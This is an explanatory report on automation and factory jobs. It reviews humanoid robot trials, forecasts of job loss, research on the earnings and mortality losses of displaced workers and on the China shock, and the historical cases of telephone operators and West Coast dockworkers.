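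BMW gave a humanoid robot a longer trial at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure, the California company that makes the robot, reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that the robot spent 11 months loading sheet metal parts into a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time and placed more than 99 percent of them correctly per shift. Each loading cycle took 84 seconds.

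The robot ran for only 1,250 hours, or 125 ten-hour shifts, which is about six months of work for one person. If each cycle served one car, 30,000 cycles would have taken 700 hours, so the robot would have been loading parts for a little over half of its running time.

| | Hyundai, Georgia | Mercedes-Benz, Hungary and Germany | BMW, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Atlas | Apollo 2 | Figure 02 |
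| Task | Putting parts in order for assembly | Picking brackets into ordered containers | Loading sheet metal for welding |
| Number of robots | About 25,000 planned worldwide | Not announced | Running time equal to 125 ten-hour shifts of one robot |
| Speed | Not yet working on the line | Not published | 84 seconds per cycle |
| Cost per robot | $130,000 | Not published | Not published |
| Status | Training, with production work from 2028 | Proof of concept | Trial that ended in 2025 |

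No direct comparison with a person's speed is available for any of the three robots, so it is hard to calculate how many workers each could replace.

### Scoring whole occupations

The best-known forecast of automation was published before any of these robots existed. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two."

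They first met with machine-learning researchers and went through the task descriptions of 70 occupations. They labeled each occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of it, and 0 if not. Then they trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features in O*NET, a federal database that describes what each occupation requires. The features measure things that machines found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability between 0 and 1, and Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation that scored above 0.7:

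Share at high risk = workers in occupations scoring above 0.7 ÷ all workers

Factory jobs had high scores, including 0.97 for team assemblers and 0.89 for sewing machine operators. These scores measure exposure and do not predict layoffs, a distinction that news coverage often missed. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that sewing machine operators will lose 15.1 percent of their jobs by 2035, despite their high score.

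The method has two weaknesses. Its labels depend on the judgment of a small group of people in one year, and it gives every worker in an occupation the same score.

### Scoring the tasks of individual workers

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn tried to fix the second problem. They used an international survey in which workers described their tasks at work, such as using their hands, reading, solving problems or dealing with colleagues. They matched the American workers in the survey to Frey and Osborne's scores, estimated how the scores varied with the tasks, and used this relationship to calculate a new score for each worker. Only 9 percent of American workers scored above 70 percent.

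Their later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), showed how much of the gap came from differences between workers in the same occupation. Scoring the same Americans by occupation put 38 percent at high risk, and allowing for those differences lowered the share to 9 percent. Many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of the day on tasks machines do badly, often working with other people.

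The lower number also has problems. This kind of statistical model tends to pull individual scores toward the average, so fewer of them exceed a high cutoff. The survey answers are broad, too. "Works with their hands" covers both dropping a bracket into a box and threading a wire through a door. And since Arntz and her colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's scores, any mistake in the 2013 labels carried over to the 2016 estimate.

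### Assemblers under both methods

In this example with invented numbers, a car plant has 1,000 assemblers divided into three groups. The example simplifies the task method by counting a job as high-risk if robots could do at least 70 percent of its hours.

| What the assembler does | Workers | Hours a robot could do | At risk by occupation | At risk by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastens the same parts at one station | 200 | 80% | 200 | 200 |
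| Fits wiring, seat belts and trim | 500 | 45% | 500 | 0 |
| Moves between stations, checks work and fixes faults | 300 | 25% | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 46% on average | 1,000 | 200 |

The occupation method counts all 1,000 jobs as at risk because they share a single score of 0.97, while the task method counts only 200 because the other workers spend most of their time on things robots can't do.

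Neither figure is the number of jobs the plant would lose, which depends on whether it can combine the remaining tasks into full-time jobs. Robots could do 46 percent of the assemblers' total hours, the work of 460 people. If the plant could combine the remaining tasks, it would need 540 assemblers and could cut 460. If those tasks were too scattered along the line to combine, it might cut little more than 200. The task method in effect assumes that a company keeps jobs as they are, but car makers redesign them all the time.

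The example also shows why better robots could change the task-based forecast abruptly. Suppose a robot learns to fit wiring and seat belts, and can do 75 percent of the second group's hours instead of 45 percent. The number of workers at risk under the task method rises from 200 to 700, although the share of all hours that robots could do rises only from 46 to 61 percent. Even if the 9 percent estimate was reasonable in 2016, it could go out of date quickly if humanoid robots get more dexterous hands.

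### Extrapolating the number of robots

In *How Robots Change the World* (2019), the forecasting company Oxford Economics based its forecast on the number of robots rather than on the tasks workers do. It estimated from past data that each additional industrial robot eliminated an average of 1.6 factory jobs. It then projected the growth in robots and concluded that up to 20 million factory jobs, about 8.5 percent of the total, could disappear worldwide by 2030.

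This method has the advantage of using the effects robots have already had, but its result depends heavily on how many robots companies buy. Oxford Economics thought there could be 20 million in the world by 2030, while the International Federation of Robotics' latest count was about five million. To reach 20 million, companies would have to add around three million a year, more than eight times the number that China, the largest buyer, installed in 2025.

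U.S. factories added about 11,500 robots in 2024. If each robot eliminated 1.6 factory jobs, the loss would be 18,400, or less than 0.2 percent of all factory jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is higher because it includes jobs outside factories.

### The older forecasts and what happened

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures show how factory employment has changed since each forecast:

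| Forecast | Approximate factory jobs that year | Change to early 2026, when there were about 12.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 12.0 million | +5% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 12.4 million | +2% |
| Oxford Economics, 2019 | 12.8 million | −2% |

The 2013 scores have been wrong for thirteen years if read as a prediction of layoffs, but the increase in employment is weak evidence about whether they were right about the technology. Factories were still recovering from the 2008 recession in 2013, and later changes in demand, tariffs and the pandemic affected employment more than robots could have. Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast period also runs until 2033.

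### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates mostly cover AI as well as robots, and they disagree at least as much as the old ones.

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers for *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*. The employers expected robots and autonomous systems to eliminate five million more jobs worldwide than they created by 2030. Unlike a list of tasks, a survey can capture companies' plans, but employers often misjudge how quickly they will adopt a technology.

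In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate labor committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to estimate how much of the work in each occupation machines could take over. The figure included 89 percent of fast-food and counter workers and 47 percent of truck drivers.

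The Senate estimate was made much like Frey and Osborne's, but with a chatbot instead of a panel of researchers. The method is easy to repeat, but the answers depend on how the staff worded the question and are not based on records of past job losses. The estimate also leaves out any new tasks and the extra sales that lower prices bring. Factory jobs can make up only a small part of the total, since manufacturing employs about 12.6 million people.

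The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, broke jobs into activities in *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025). It found that existing technology could do activities that take up 57 percent of American working hours. Software could do 44 percent and robots 13 percent. McKinsey described what was technically possible and did not predict job losses.

In 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that production jobs would fall 0.4 percent by 2035, by far the lowest estimate. The bureau assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, so its projection does not account for a sudden change such as cheap, reliable humanoids could bring.

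Hyundai's plans are large enough that job losses could exceed that projection. The company wants an American factory that can build up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year. A robot that worked two shifts at 60 percent of a person's speed would replace 1.2 workers. If all the robots went to American plants, one year's production would replace 36,000 workers, about the number of jobs the bureau expects production occupations to lose in ten years. Ten years at that rate would replace 360,000 workers, or 4 percent of production jobs.

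That is a high estimate, because Hyundai will send many of the robots to plants abroad, and lower costs could raise sales. Some of the workers would also not be counted in production jobs, because federal statistics classify many people who move and sort parts as material movers. Even so, 36,000 is small beside the 867,700 production openings the bureau expects each year. Companies across the country could make room for that many robots by hiring less, though a single plant that installed several hundred in a year might not be able to.

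## What happened to factory workers who lost their jobs

Most American factory workers who lose a job they have held for years find another one, but more than half of those who return to full-time work earn less than before. For long-serving workers, the loss in earnings can last twenty years. This evidence covers plant closings and layoffs of every kind, because federal surveys do not record whether automation caused the job loss. It applies to automation only if losing a job to a machine affects workers in much the same way as losing one to a plant closing or foreign competition.

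### Who finds work again

Every two years the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households about job displacement in the previous three calendar years, focusing on people who had been with their employer for at least three years. Its *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 3.3 million such people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, including 642,000 in manufacturing. That was 215,000 more manufacturing workers than between 2021 and 2023.

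Their situation in January 2026 appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker*:

| Industry of the lost job | Working | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 68.6% | 13.5% | 17.9% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 60.6% | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| All industries | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |

Age mattered more than industry in whether displaced workers found new jobs. Of those aged 25 to 54, 72.9 percent were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and older. About 45 percent of displaced workers had received written advance notice, and they were not measurably more likely to be working than the others.

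Two years earlier, 57.4 percent of displaced factory workers had found new jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024). The 11-point rise since then may be due to chance, because the sample is small and the bureau does not list manufacturing among the industries where the rate clearly changed.

Pay has moved the other way. In January 2024, 62 percent of displaced workers who had gone from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before. By January 2026 the share had dropped to about 49 percent. Factory workers did somewhat worse than average, as the counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* show:

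| New full-time pay compared with the old job | Factory workers | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% lower | 117,000 (33%) | 369,000 (27%) |
| Lower, by less than 20% | 84,000 (24%) | 317,000 (24%) |
| The same, or up to 20% higher | 94,000 (26%) | 354,000 (26%) |
| At least 20% higher | 62,000 (17%) | 302,000 (23%) |

The table leaves out everyone who had no job, worked part time, became self-employed or did not report their old pay. Only 156,000 of the 642,000 displaced factory workers, about a quarter, reported a new full-time job that paid at least as much as the old one.

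Even these figures probably understate the damage. They compare a worker's new pay with the old pay, not with what the worker would be earning if the plant had kept them on. They also cover three years at most, which is too short to show whether people catch up.

### Measuring the loss

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, solved both problems with administrative records from Pennsylvania. Employers there reported every worker's pay to the state each quarter, so the economists could follow a 5 percent sample of workers from 1974 to 1986.

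The records did not show why people left their jobs, so Jacobson and his colleagues looked for workers who had left firms whose employment had fallen at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. Most of these workers had probably lost their jobs, though a few will have quit. The economists kept only workers with at least six years at the firm and firms with at least 50 employees, which gave them 6,435 displaced workers. They compared this group with workers who stayed with one employer throughout.

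For each worker group they measured the change in average pay, then subtracted one change from the other:

Loss = (change in pay of workers who kept their jobs) − (change in pay of displaced workers)

The figures for people who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 show how this works. All amounts are annual pay in 1987 dollars, and rounding accounts for the odd dollar:

| | Displaced in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap |
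|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974 to 1979 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |
| Change | −$2,108 | +$3,095 | $5,203 |

Most of the displaced workers' loss was the raises they missed, so comparing only their own earnings before and after the layoffs would put the loss at just about $2,100 a year. The method assumes that the earnings gap between displaced workers and the comparison group would have stayed at $2,804 if nobody had lost a job. Earlier data support this assumption, because the gap hardly moved until a year or two before the layoffs.

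Displaced workers' pay began to fall about three years before they left, as struggling firms cut overtime and sent people home for weeks at a time. Comparing their later pay with their pay in the last year at the firm would miss that part of the loss.

### The Pennsylvania results

Five years after losing their jobs, the workers were earning less than they would have otherwise, by about 25 percent of their 1979 pay. For someone who had earned $60,000, that is $15,000 a year. The loss barely shrank after the third year. At most a quarter of the money lost over the period was due to unemployment, and the rest came from lower pay in new jobs.

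The losses varied a great deal:

| Group | Loss in the fifth year, as a share of 1979 pay |
|---|---|
| Factory workers who found a job in the same detailed industry | 17% |
| Factory workers who found a job in another manufacturing industry | 19% |
| Factory workers who found a job outside manufacturing | 38% |
| Workers displaced from steel and other primary metals | 40% |
| Workers displaced from transportation, communication and utilities | 33% |
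| Displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982 | 34% |
| Displaced in Philadelphia in 1985 | 19% |

Pittsburgh's steel industry was collapsing in 1982, while Philadelphia's economy was growing in 1985. Even in Philadelphia, experienced workers who lost their jobs ended up earning nearly a fifth less.

The 25 percent figure could be too low. About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left shrinking firms never appeared in Pennsylvania's pay records again, and Jacobson and his colleagues dropped them from the sample. Some had moved to another state or started a business, but others must have been out of work. Counting them all as earning nothing would raise the average loss by about 15 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 25 and 40 percent.

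But workers with six or more years at one firm made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally in the early 1980s. Pennsylvania was also a bad place to lose a job. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the analysis for Connecticut, which had a healthier economy. Earnings losses there started above 30 percent and were as much as 15 percent six years later. In both states the losses fell mainly on people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and Pennsylvania had an unusually high share of them.

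### Twenty years of lost pay

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) extended the comparison to the whole country and a much longer period. They used Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005 after at least three years with their employer.

Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, while men who lost them in better times earned 25 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the recession group still earned 15 to 20 percent less than expected, and the other group about 10 percent less.

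Davis and von Wachter added up displaced men's losses over two decades, discounting future money at 5 percent a year, so $10,000 lost ten years from now counts as about $6,100 today. The average loss was 1.4 years of former pay for men displaced when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years for men displaced when it was above 8 percent. For a worker who earned $60,000 a year, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000.

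A finer breakdown shows how quickly the cost climbs. The last column gives the constant yearly loss over twenty years that would add up to the same discounted total:

| Unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of former pay | Loss for a worker on $60,000 | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 | $4,900 |
| 5 to 5.9% | 1.56 | $93,600 | $7,200 |
| 6 to 6.9% | 1.58 | $94,800 | $7,200 |
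| 7 to 7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 | $9,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 | $12,900 |

By these estimates, laying someone off at 4 percent unemployment does well under half as much financial harm as laying off the same person at 9 percent. A company installing machines has some control over the timing of its layoffs.

Men in their thirties lost about 8 percent of their remaining lifetime earnings, compared with about 16 percent for men in their forties and 24 percent for men in their fifties. Women lost the equivalent of 1.5 years of their pay, similar to the 1.7 years men lost.

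Firms may lay off their weakest workers, who might have fallen behind anyway. Von Wachter and two colleagues had already tested this by comparing everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not shrink, and they found similar losses. The comparison group affects the estimate more. Including people who quit or left in smaller layoffs lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter, which would still leave the average loss above a year's pay.

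These are not typical layoffs, though. American employers made about nine million layoffs a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think many of them, perhaps most, caused little hardship. A warehouse worker who loses a job after four months, for example, usually has little seniority to lose.

### Why pay stays low

Long service can raise a worker's pay above what other employers would offer, and the worker loses that extra pay when the job ends. A machinist who knows the quirks of one plant's equipment is worth more there than anywhere else. A union contract may have pushed pay above the going rate. Some firms also pay people less than their work is worth when they are young and more when they are old, so a worker dismissed at 45 has been underpaid for years and loses the higher pay that would have followed.

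The Pennsylvania results suggest that all of these play a part. Unions were strong in steel, where losses were largest, but workers displaced from shops and wholesalers, where unions were rare, still lost 29 percent. Knowing the industry helped little, since factory workers who stayed in the same narrowly defined industry lost 17 percent, almost as much as those who moved to a different kind of factory. Most of what these workers lost must therefore have been tied to their particular employer.

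Economists do not have a good explanation for why the losses were so large. When Davis and von Wachter ran standard models of unemployment, in which people search for jobs and gradually move up to better ones, even the version that came closest produced losses only a quarter as large as the real ones.

### Health and families

Losing a long-held job also appears to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania pay records to Social Security's records of deaths between 1980 and 2006. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The gap then shrank quickly, but twenty years later the death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher than expected.

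A large percentage increase in the death rate can mean few additional deaths. If 4 in every 1,000 men of a certain age would normally die in a year, a rise of 50 to 100 percent means 2 to 4 more deaths per 1,000. The smaller percentage increase in later years can mean as many additional deaths, because it applies to older men, whose death rates are much higher. If their death rates stayed higher for the rest of their lives, the men would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

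Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was so deep. Lost health insurance can't be the whole explanation, since other economists have found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where the state provides health care. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2020) found that a man's displacement raised his partner's risk of death as well as his own.

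Davis and von Wachter cite studies in which parents' job loss set back their children's schooling, and sons earned less if their fathers' pay had fallen permanently.

### The China shock

Research on Chinese imports began by looking at places, whereas studies of mass layoffs follow people and pay little attention to where they live. China's exports grew quickly in the 1990s and faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics lost sales. Economists call this the China shock.

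David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured how exposed each commuting zone was to imports from China. For each industry, they divided the growth in these imports by the number of Americans who work in the industry, multiplied the result by the industry's share of the zone's workers, and then added up the industries. If furniture imports rise by $50,000 for every American furniture worker, a zone with 4 percent of its workers in furniture plants has an exposure of $2,000 per worker from furniture alone, and a zone with 0.5 percent has $250. Acemoglu and Restrepo later adapted this kind of score for robots.

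American imports could also rise because Americans were buying more furniture, and that demand would help local plants. To remove that effect, Autor and his colleagues used China's sales to other rich countries to predict each industry's imports, much as the robot study used data on robots in Europe.

Their first study, published in 2013, found that every extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points over a decade. The two zones in the furniture example would differ by about one point, or roughly 500 factory jobs for every 50,000 working-age residents.

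*The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of the research, estimates that Chinese imports eliminated about 560,000 American factory jobs from 1999 to 2011 in the industries that competed directly with them. Including those industries' suppliers raises the estimate to about 985,000 factory jobs, or about one in six of the roughly 5.8 million that American factories lost over those years. Including businesses outside manufacturing raises it to about two million jobs. Like the total for robots, these totals can miss benefits that reached the whole country, such as lower prices.

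Most people stayed in places that lost jobs, though economists once expected them to leave, which would have spread the damage thinly. Native-born residents never left exposed zones in greater numbers, and the response among immigrants faded with time. Many residents had been born in the state and had family there, which may be why they stayed.

With so few people leaving, local wages and the share of people working or looking for work stayed low for at least a decade after the imports began to rise. The 2013 study suggests that government payments replaced only around a tenth of the lost wages. It found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker cut wage income by about $550 a year per adult and raised payments such as disability, retirement and medical benefits by about $58 per person. The comparison is approximate because the two figures use slightly different populations.

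### Places recovered and workers did not

The first studies ended in 2007 or soon after, so they could not show whether the exposed places recovered. In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed these places to 2019. They also tracked individuals by linking census data to employers' pay records.

Areas exposed to import competition never regained their factory jobs, but after 2010 growth in other jobs more than made up for the loss. *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, estimates that by 2019 the imports had raised employment outside manufacturing by about 3.5 percentage points and total employment by about 2 points. The new jobs were mostly in restaurants and hotels, shops, medical services and schools, which tend to pay less than factories.

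Autor and colleagues found that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled nearly all the new positions in the recovery, and hardly any went to former factory workers changing careers. People who had worked in local factories when the imports arrived were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or move to lower-paid work, and less likely to take a job in another part of the country. Workers without college degrees and those who already earned little fared worst.

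An exposed place could therefore gain jobs while a smaller share of its residents worked. In an invented town with 1,000 adults, 700 have jobs. Its factory closes and 100 people lose their jobs. Sixty find work in shops or warehouses at lower pay, and 40 never work again. Over the next fifteen years, 150 more adults come of age or move in, and a new hospital and some restaurants hire 120 of them. The town now has 780 jobs, 80 more than before, but 1,150 adults, so the share with a job has fallen from 70 to 68 percent. Local officials could correctly announce a jobs recovery, even though it did not help the 40 people who stopped working.

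Commuting-zone data can give an incomplete picture of how robots affect workers. Even if the number of jobs in a car-making area returns to its old level, workers displaced by robots may still be out of work or earning less.

### Whether machines cause the same losses

A factory tends to lay off fewer workers when it automates than when it closes or loses business to Chinese imports. Factories that can't compete with imports often shut, but one that buys robots usually stays open, with lower costs and perhaps more orders. It can find other work for its welders or wait for some of them to retire, as German factories mostly did. When a factory stays open, its suppliers also keep their customer, and the town keeps most of its payroll and tax revenue.

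*Untangling Trade and Technology*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, compares how Chinese imports and computers affected local employment between 1990 and 2007, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Trade vs. technology, in terms of their labor market effects* (2013). Places exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs, including clerical and managerial ones. Places with a lot of routine work that computers could take over did not lose jobs overall, though the mix shifted from middling jobs toward better and worse ones. This is decent evidence that technology harmed local employment less than trade did, but the study measures the effect of computers, and places with many industrial robots did lose jobs.

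The studies of pay losses also exclude many of the job cuts that automation is likely to cause. In both the Pennsylvania and the national data, workers count as displaced only if their firm shrank by at least 30 percent. If a firm with 1,000 workers buys robots and dismisses 100 people, none of the 100 would count. Workers who leave firms making smaller cuts lose less pay on average, and for less time, but that group includes people who quit for something better.

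Long-serving workers who lose their jobs earn less afterward because they lose their seniority and union rate, and their knowledge of the plant no longer raises their pay. This happens whether a robot replaced them or the plant closed. Some displaced workers may do worse when a machine is the cause. A welder whose plant loses its orders to a Chinese competitor can look for welding work at another factory, but if robots can do that kind of welding, other factories will be buying them too. The worker may then have to leave manufacturing, which doubled the loss in Pennsylvania. On a salary of $60,000, that means losing almost $23,000 a year instead of about $10,000 to $12,000.

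Automation can lead to announced layoffs as well as slower hiring. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), from a firm that helps dismissed employees find work, counts 116,175 job cuts between January and August 2026 that employers attributed to artificial intelligence. That was about 22 percent of all the cuts American employers announced, and more than for any other reason. Employers choose the reason they give, and AI may sound better to investors than falling sales. The count also includes office jobs. Even so, the report weakens the assumption that companies will bring in machines only as fast as people retire.

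The pay losses that followed mass layoffs are a reasonable estimate of what a long-serving factory worker would lose if displaced by a robot, though perhaps a low one if the whole industry automates. The China shock is a poorer guide to what happens to the worker's town, except where a competitor that uses robots forces the local plant to close. French and Spanish companies that did not buy robots lost jobs to rivals that did, and the effect on their workers would be much like that of losing jobs to imports.

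Long-haul truck drivers live all over the country, so few towns would lose a large part of their payroll at once. Because drivers at the big truckload carriers often change employers, they have little seniority to lose, and their losses would depend mainly on what other driving jobs pay. Less-than-truckload drivers are more like Pennsylvania's steelworkers, with long careers and union pay.

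## Telephone operators and dockworkers: two occupations replaced by machines

Telephone operators and dockworkers both lost much of their work to machines in the twentieth century. When American cities switched to dial telephones, women who were already operators suffered, especially those over 25, but young women who might have become operators found other jobs at about the same rate as before. On the West Coast docks, the union let employers bring in machines in return for payments and guarantees, which protected established dockworkers but not casual workers or people the ports had not yet hired.

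### How dial telephones replaced operators

In the early 1900s an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work grew faster than the number of customers, because operators had to be able to connect every new customer to all the others. By the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, was the largest American employer, and about half its workers were operators. Most operators were women aged 25 or younger.

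Dial telephones let callers make connections themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the telephone exchange. Local companies took two or three years to prepare, then converted a small city to dial service in a few minutes. AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to reduce the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls.

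Cities switched to machines at different times, which allowed Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) to measure the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar factory town 10 miles away, did not until 1939. Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the machines. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with almost 2,600 that did not, leaving out the largest cities because those switched one district at a time.

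The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched. National totals, calculated here from their census figures, hid most of this:

| Year | All operators in the telephone industry | Young, white, American-born women | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 134,600 | 92,200 | 42,400 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 107,800 | 74,300 |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 42,500 | 110,200 |

The number of telephone operators grew by 35 percent in the 1920s because Americans were making more calls, even though almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930. In the 1930s the number of operators fell by only 16 percent, but the number of young operators fell by 61 percent. The remaining work required experience, so it went mostly to older women.

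Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, confirmed that dial service reduced operator jobs but found the result less secure than it had seemed. Operator jobs were already growing unusually fast in cities that were about to switch to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross had adjusted for each city's population in the same census year, which hid part of this faster growth because a growing city gains both operators and residents.

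With the original adjustment, the result holds as long as the two groups of cities did not drift apart for other reasons by more than 2.15 times the largest drift seen before the switch. With population and employment figures from 1910, the limit falls to 0.70 times that earlier drift. But the earlier drift was toward more operator jobs, so if it had continued, dial service would have eliminated more jobs than estimated.

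### The women who were already operators

Researchers usually trace people from one census to the next by name, birthplace and year of birth, but this method fails when women change their names at marriage. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census and marriage records to pages about their ancestors. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years, between a sixth and a fifth of those they searched for. To make the sample more representative, they gave extra weight to the kinds of women who tend to be missing from family trees.

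They compared operators with other working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighborhood:

Effect = (operators − similar women, in cities that switched) − (operators − similar women, in cities that did not)

Comparing neighbors removes the effect of the local economy. Comparing cities removes the usual tendency of operators to leave the job.

| Age at the first census | Still operators ten years later, no switch | Still operators ten years later, after a switch | Effect of the switch on having any job |
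|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 17% | 12% | −4 points |
| 21 to 25 | 25% | 17% | −3 points |
| 26 and over | 40% | 26% | −7 points |
| All ages | 25% | 16% | −4 points |

The percentages are approximate because they measure how much more likely operators were than their neighbors to hold the job, but very few neighbors became operators. The employment effect for women aged 21 to 25 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

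About three-quarters of operators left the occupation within ten years even where no machine replaced them. Automation raised that share to about 84 percent. Among women over 25, the share rose from 60 to 74 percent, and around half of the additional women who left stopped working altogether. Older operators also became more likely to move away.

Operators who kept working ended up in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. The loss among long-serving Pennsylvania factory workers was 25 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Feigenbaum and Gross had no record of each woman's pay and used the typical pay for her occupation in 1940. The 5 percent figure therefore leaves out any pay cut within an occupation and any time without work.

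The federal Women's Bureau published a survey in 1933 of 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year after the job loss, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and the rest, about a third, apparently had no work. Many of those with jobs had spent time unemployed and now earned less. Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the women. The operators had little bargaining power because company unions had replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s.

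### The women who would have become operators

The operator jobs that disappeared were only about 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, but a much larger share of these women would have held one at some point. AT&T memos describe turnover of up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators had to hire 400 people over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off an early job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in these age groups.

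Young women kept working at about the same rate. After a switch, the share of them working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 points. This was almost exactly offset by gains in restaurant work (0.81 points), typing and secretarial work (0.52), beauty parlor work (0.12) and office machine work (0.05).

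Their new occupations paid about 1 percent less overall and about 2 percent less for women aged 16 to 20, who often became waitresses. Women aged 21 to 25 were more likely to become secretaries, who earned about as much as operators.

The estimated change in total employment has a standard error of 0.43 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9. That range includes a loss as large as all the operator jobs. The matching growth in other occupations is good evidence that most women found other work, but it does not rule out some loss.

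Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new work for women who would otherwise have become operators, an example of the reinstatement effect. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. Cheaper or faster telephone service can't explain the new jobs, because companies typically raised their rates when they switched to dialing, and dialing saved businesses less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. Where the early Depression was most severe, however, young women's employment fell after the switch, and cities that relied heavily on manufacturing also adjusted less well.

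### The West Coast dock agreement of 1960

Until the late 1950s, dockworkers on the West Coast moved much of the cargo by hand. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that slowed the spread of machines. The rules limited how much cargo a hoist could lift at once, set minimum crew sizes and sometimes made dockworkers handle the same cargo twice.

On October 18, 1960, the union gave up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change their methods, use labor-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men," but did not let them make individual workers work harder or less safely. Under the new rules, a crew loading a ship by hand needed at least 13 men, including a gang boss, but only nine if machines stowed the cargo.

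In return, employers paid into a fund:

$1.5 million already collected + 5.5 years × $5 million = $29 million

The money paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. A retiring longshoreman could receive $7,920, equal to $220 a month from age 62 to 65. If work became scarce, the union and employers could make older men retire early on $320 a month. Longshoremen who stayed were guaranteed 35 hours' pay a week, worth $111.65 in mid-1963.

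The guarantee covered hours lost because of the new methods, but not hours lost because trade had declined. If the fund ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion. An illegal strike could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, which gave the union a strong reason to prevent one.

Only men already fully registered as longshoremen or clerks could benefit from the fund. Partly registered workers, known as B men, got nothing, nor did casual workers or anyone who registered later.

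Employers probably gained more financially from the agreement than workers did. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco's docks, estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. If so, the fund gave workers less than 15 cents of every dollar saved. But without an agreement, workers might have lost the same jobs and received less.

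### What containers did to dock work

Shipping containers soon changed dock work more than the machines already in use in 1960 had. A factory or warehouse packs goods into a large steel box, and a crane lifts the whole box on or off the ship, so dockworkers no longer handle the goods inside.

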